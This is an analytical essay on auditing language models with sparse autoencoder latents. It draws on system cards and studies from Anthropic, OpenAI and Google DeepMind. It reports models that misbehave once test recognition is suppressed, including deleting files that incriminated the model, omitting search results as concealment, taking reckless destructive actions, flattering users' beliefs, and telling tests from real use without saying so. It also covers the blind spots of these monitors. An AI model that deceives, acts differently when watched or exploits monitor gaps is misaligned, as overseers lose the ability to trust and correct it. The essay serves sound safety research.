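| Test | Replies that mention a test | Misbehavior, unmodified model | Misbehavior with a direction suppressed |
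|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | None | Up to 8% or 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | None | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | None | None |

Suppressing ten random latents produced no misbehavior on the honeypots, so general disruption of the model does not explain the effect. By the rule of three, a model with no failures on 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and some versions with other latents suppressed misbehaved more often than that. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots with no intervention, so recognizing tests accounts for at most part of the newer model's improvement.

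One scenario comes closest to a case that testing outputs alone would have missed. The model had a chance to delete files that incriminated it, and it normally refused without mentioning a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic reads this as suggestive evidence that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal, but allows that the intervention may have damaged the model's reasoning instead. The direction was one of the four that came from paired texts, so this example did not need the dictionary.

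An analysis without any intervention gave weaker support. The researchers collected 1,000 of an earlier snapshot's replies to the honeypots and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining replies, the strengths of four latents predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance.

An output-based method also pointed to unspoken awareness. It compares the scores that two versions of a model give to each possible next token, and exaggerates the difference:

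$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{amplified}} = \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{new}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{old}})$$

At α = 0 this is the new model, and at α = 1 the gap between the versions doubles. Text sampled from the amplified scores more often mentioned being tested, and did so earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 itself had not mentioned it. The method needs two versions of the model and their output scores, but no activations.

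The latents were also less conspicuous than the audit's summary suggests. The lists of latents that rose most include ones for word fragments, colons in data files and the syntax of a programming language. People had replaced the machine-written labels of all four latents the researchers singled out, and the card does not give the originals. An auditor who relied on automatic labels might have overlooked these four latents.

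The audit examined the model's internals, but most of its inputs came from behavioral tests or similar prompts. It got more information out of each prompt without covering more kinds of prompt. That was enough to answer a question about the tests themselves, but it would not be enough for the coding assistant, because none of the eight sets would contain its trigger phrase. Anthropic reports finding no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but cautions that this does not rule out deception.

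### A latent that explained an odd transcript

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers started from a reply in which an early snapshot of the model left out search results it had read. An automated tester had invented the results, which claimed that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model instead told the user that interpretability research was progressing well.

The researchers ran this transcript through a dictionary of about 3 million latents, trained on a middle layer of an early post-training snapshot. A latent for prompt injections (instructions planted in outside text to hijack a model) was active on the search results. Before the reply, latents for "ignoring prompt injections" and "holding back one's true thoughts" were active. Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly recognized the results as planted and that it represented leaving them out of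 its reply as a kind of concealment.

A person reading the transcript could already see the omission. The latents added a reason for it and a way to find more cases. The researchers looked for the same latents in a random subset of transcripts from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards, and found the same pattern in some of them. In one, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. The card does not say how many transcripts they searched or how many matched.

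The researchers also checked the interpretation using only text, by having the model continue the transcript as though it were a document analyzing the exchange. Of 30 such analyses, 12 included the observation that the reply could count as uncooperative or deceptive. This supports the reading of the "holding back" latent, but an auditor without a dictionary could have reached much the same conclusion about this transcript.

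Another latent in the same dictionary shows why such a check is needed. It was active on scams and other frauds, often ones involving a false identity, but also when users asked the model to play a human character. In one case it was active on an instruction to write empathetic, professional emails, before anything deceptive appeared in the prompt. Anthropic could not rule out that the model regarded role-play as deceptive. Anyone monitoring a deployed model with a deception latent would get false alarms from ordinary uses like these, and the card does not estimate how often.

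Because of the earlier findings on test awareness, Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 without the environments it suspected of encouraging the model to think about tests. The model still remarked on testing in writing more often as training went on, ending at about the level of Sonnet 4.5, but suppressing the related directions increased misbehavior only modestly. In the automated audits, suppressing random latents also increased misbehavior, though less, so some of the increase probably came from disturbing the model's activations in general.

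### Later cards

By February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 listed SAE latents alongside other tools, including attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the output, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's warning that its measure of test awareness had become misleading. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than Opus 4.5 did, which looked like progress, but analysis by Anthropic and outsiders suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without saying so. The passage does not attribute this finding to any one method, so it supports looking beyond the model's written remarks but does not specifically support using dictionaries.

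For Claude Mythos Preview, SAE latents became part of routine monitoring. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party guide to the model's card, describes an SAE trained on a post-training snapshot, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *Section 4b* of the guide describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled post-training transcripts, checked latents for deception, test awareness, distress and reward hacking, and flagged transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile. This cutoff picks out the most extreme transcripts in a sample, but someone still has to judge whether they are bad.

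This pipeline is closer to a broad search than the Sonnet 4.5 audit was, because the transcripts come from training and nobody has to suspect a particular one beforehand. But somebody has to choose the concepts, and a list led by deception and distress would not include a latent for a trigger phrase. The phrase could still lead to an alarm if it occurred in training and, as in the abstraction reply discussed earlier, made the model represent its own action as deceptive.

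In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Behavioral tests had found these actions, and interpretability analyses added evidence about how the model represented them, indicating that it was aware they were transgressive. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, published the same month, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Sonnet 5's outputs also suggested this, since it mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did.

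An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card underestimates test awareness. It also objects that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to feature dictionaries when a developer's own model writes the labels. If the labeling model and the model that grades outputs overlook the same kind of danger, adding a dictionary to the tests gives less independent protection than it seems to.

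### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's publications explain misbehavior that researchers had already seen. After the study of persona latents, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed a weakness of comparing two models, which is that the latents that change most need not cause the behavior. Their method needs only one model, and prompts to which it sometimes replies well and sometimes badly. For each reply they estimate how much latent *i* contributed on a token of the prompt:

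$$\delta_i = -(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here **a** is the activation on that token, **ā** is the average activation over many prompts, and **d**ᵢ is the latent's direction. The gradient **g** gives the change in the reply's loss for a small change in the activation, where a higher loss means a less likely reply. The product approximates how much the loss would rise if the activation along **d**ᵢ were set to its average. The researchers average the product over the prompt and subtract the result for a good reply from the result for a bad one. One gradient calculation per reply covers every latent, while testing them directly would take a separate model run for each of about 2 million latents.

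The researchers used 35 pairs of replies from a model trained to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The same latent ranked first for both models. Strengthening it raised misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. Nobody would have predicted a link between the two problems from the outputs alone, so this is a real discovery. But an auditor who read only the ordinary web text that activated the latent most strongly might have thought it harmless, because a language model described that text as long political arguments. The output words closest to the latent's direction were a better warning, since they included "outrage", "revolt" and "evil". Strengthening the latent produced provocative and often violent rhetoric. The method also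 requires bad replies to start with. An auditor of the coding assistant would need a program containing the security hole, and by the time she had one she would usually have the phrase as well.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same GPT-4o dictionary as the persona study and found that latents for helpful assistants weakened after training on bad advice.

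Google DeepMind has released tools for auditing but has not reported an audit that used them. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues list auditing games, in which SAEs would help to uncover hidden goals or deceptive planning, among the open problems they hope others will take up. They disclose that they trained the base-model dictionaries on text like Gemma 3's own training data. For the chat models, they continued training on user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with replies written by Gemma. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that every base-model SAE has such a chat version. McDougall and colleagues also released some SAEs trained from several seeds, so an outside auditor can check whether a latent recurs across seeds.

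### What the developers leave out

| Model | Latents | Text used to train the dictionary | Text on which researchers read the latents | What the outputs had already shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 1 million, judging by the latents' numbering | Not stated | Eight sets of prompts, mostly tests | Frequent remarks about being tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 3 million | Not stated | An odd audit transcript, then a sample of training transcripts | The omitted search results |
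| GPT-4o, trained on bad advice | About 2 million | Documents like the base model's training data | Prompts that provoke misaligned replies | The misaligned replies |
| Gemma 3 | Up to about 1 million | Documents like the model's training data, then chat | No audit reported | No audit reported |

None of these accounts reports training a dictionary on long transcripts of agents working through many steps with tools, though Anthropic may have done so, since it does not describe its training text. The Opus 4.5 researchers seem to have read latents on such transcripts when they searched reinforcement learning data, but this does not add latents for things that happen only there. In the refusal experiment, a dictionary trained on web pages had no clean latent for refusing a request. A dictionary trained without agent transcripts might similarly lack one for hiding a failed test from a supervisor.

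Anthropic checked that the Sonnet 4.5 dictionary worked on other snapshots of the model by confirming that its reconstruction error and number of active latents stayed about the same. Both measures are averages, and the refusal experiment showed that an average can hide the loss of an important concept.

The reports show that the method sometimes helps, since researchers learned something new about Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and used it. The reports cannot show how often the method fails, because developers choose which cases to publish and have nothing to report when an audit misses a danger.

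The most useful thing developers could add to their reports is whether the dictionary had a latent for each failure discovered after release, and how that latent was labeled. They usually still have the dictionary and can run the transcript of the failure through it. If no relevant latent is active, the dictionary had a gap. If one is active and correctly labeled, nobody ran the right kind of text before release. If one is active but has a harmless label, the label was wrong. Dozens of such cases would give a rough miss rate for natural behaviors and show which of the three problems is most common.

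The composition of the training text matters almost as much, especially how much of it is chat and agent transcripts, because without it an outsider cannot tell whether a missing latent means that the model lacks the concept. Developers could also publish how many searches found nothing and how many latents are alive. If all 3 million latents for Opus 4.5 were alive, the rule Templeton and colleagues found would give a threshold of about 1 token in 3 million.
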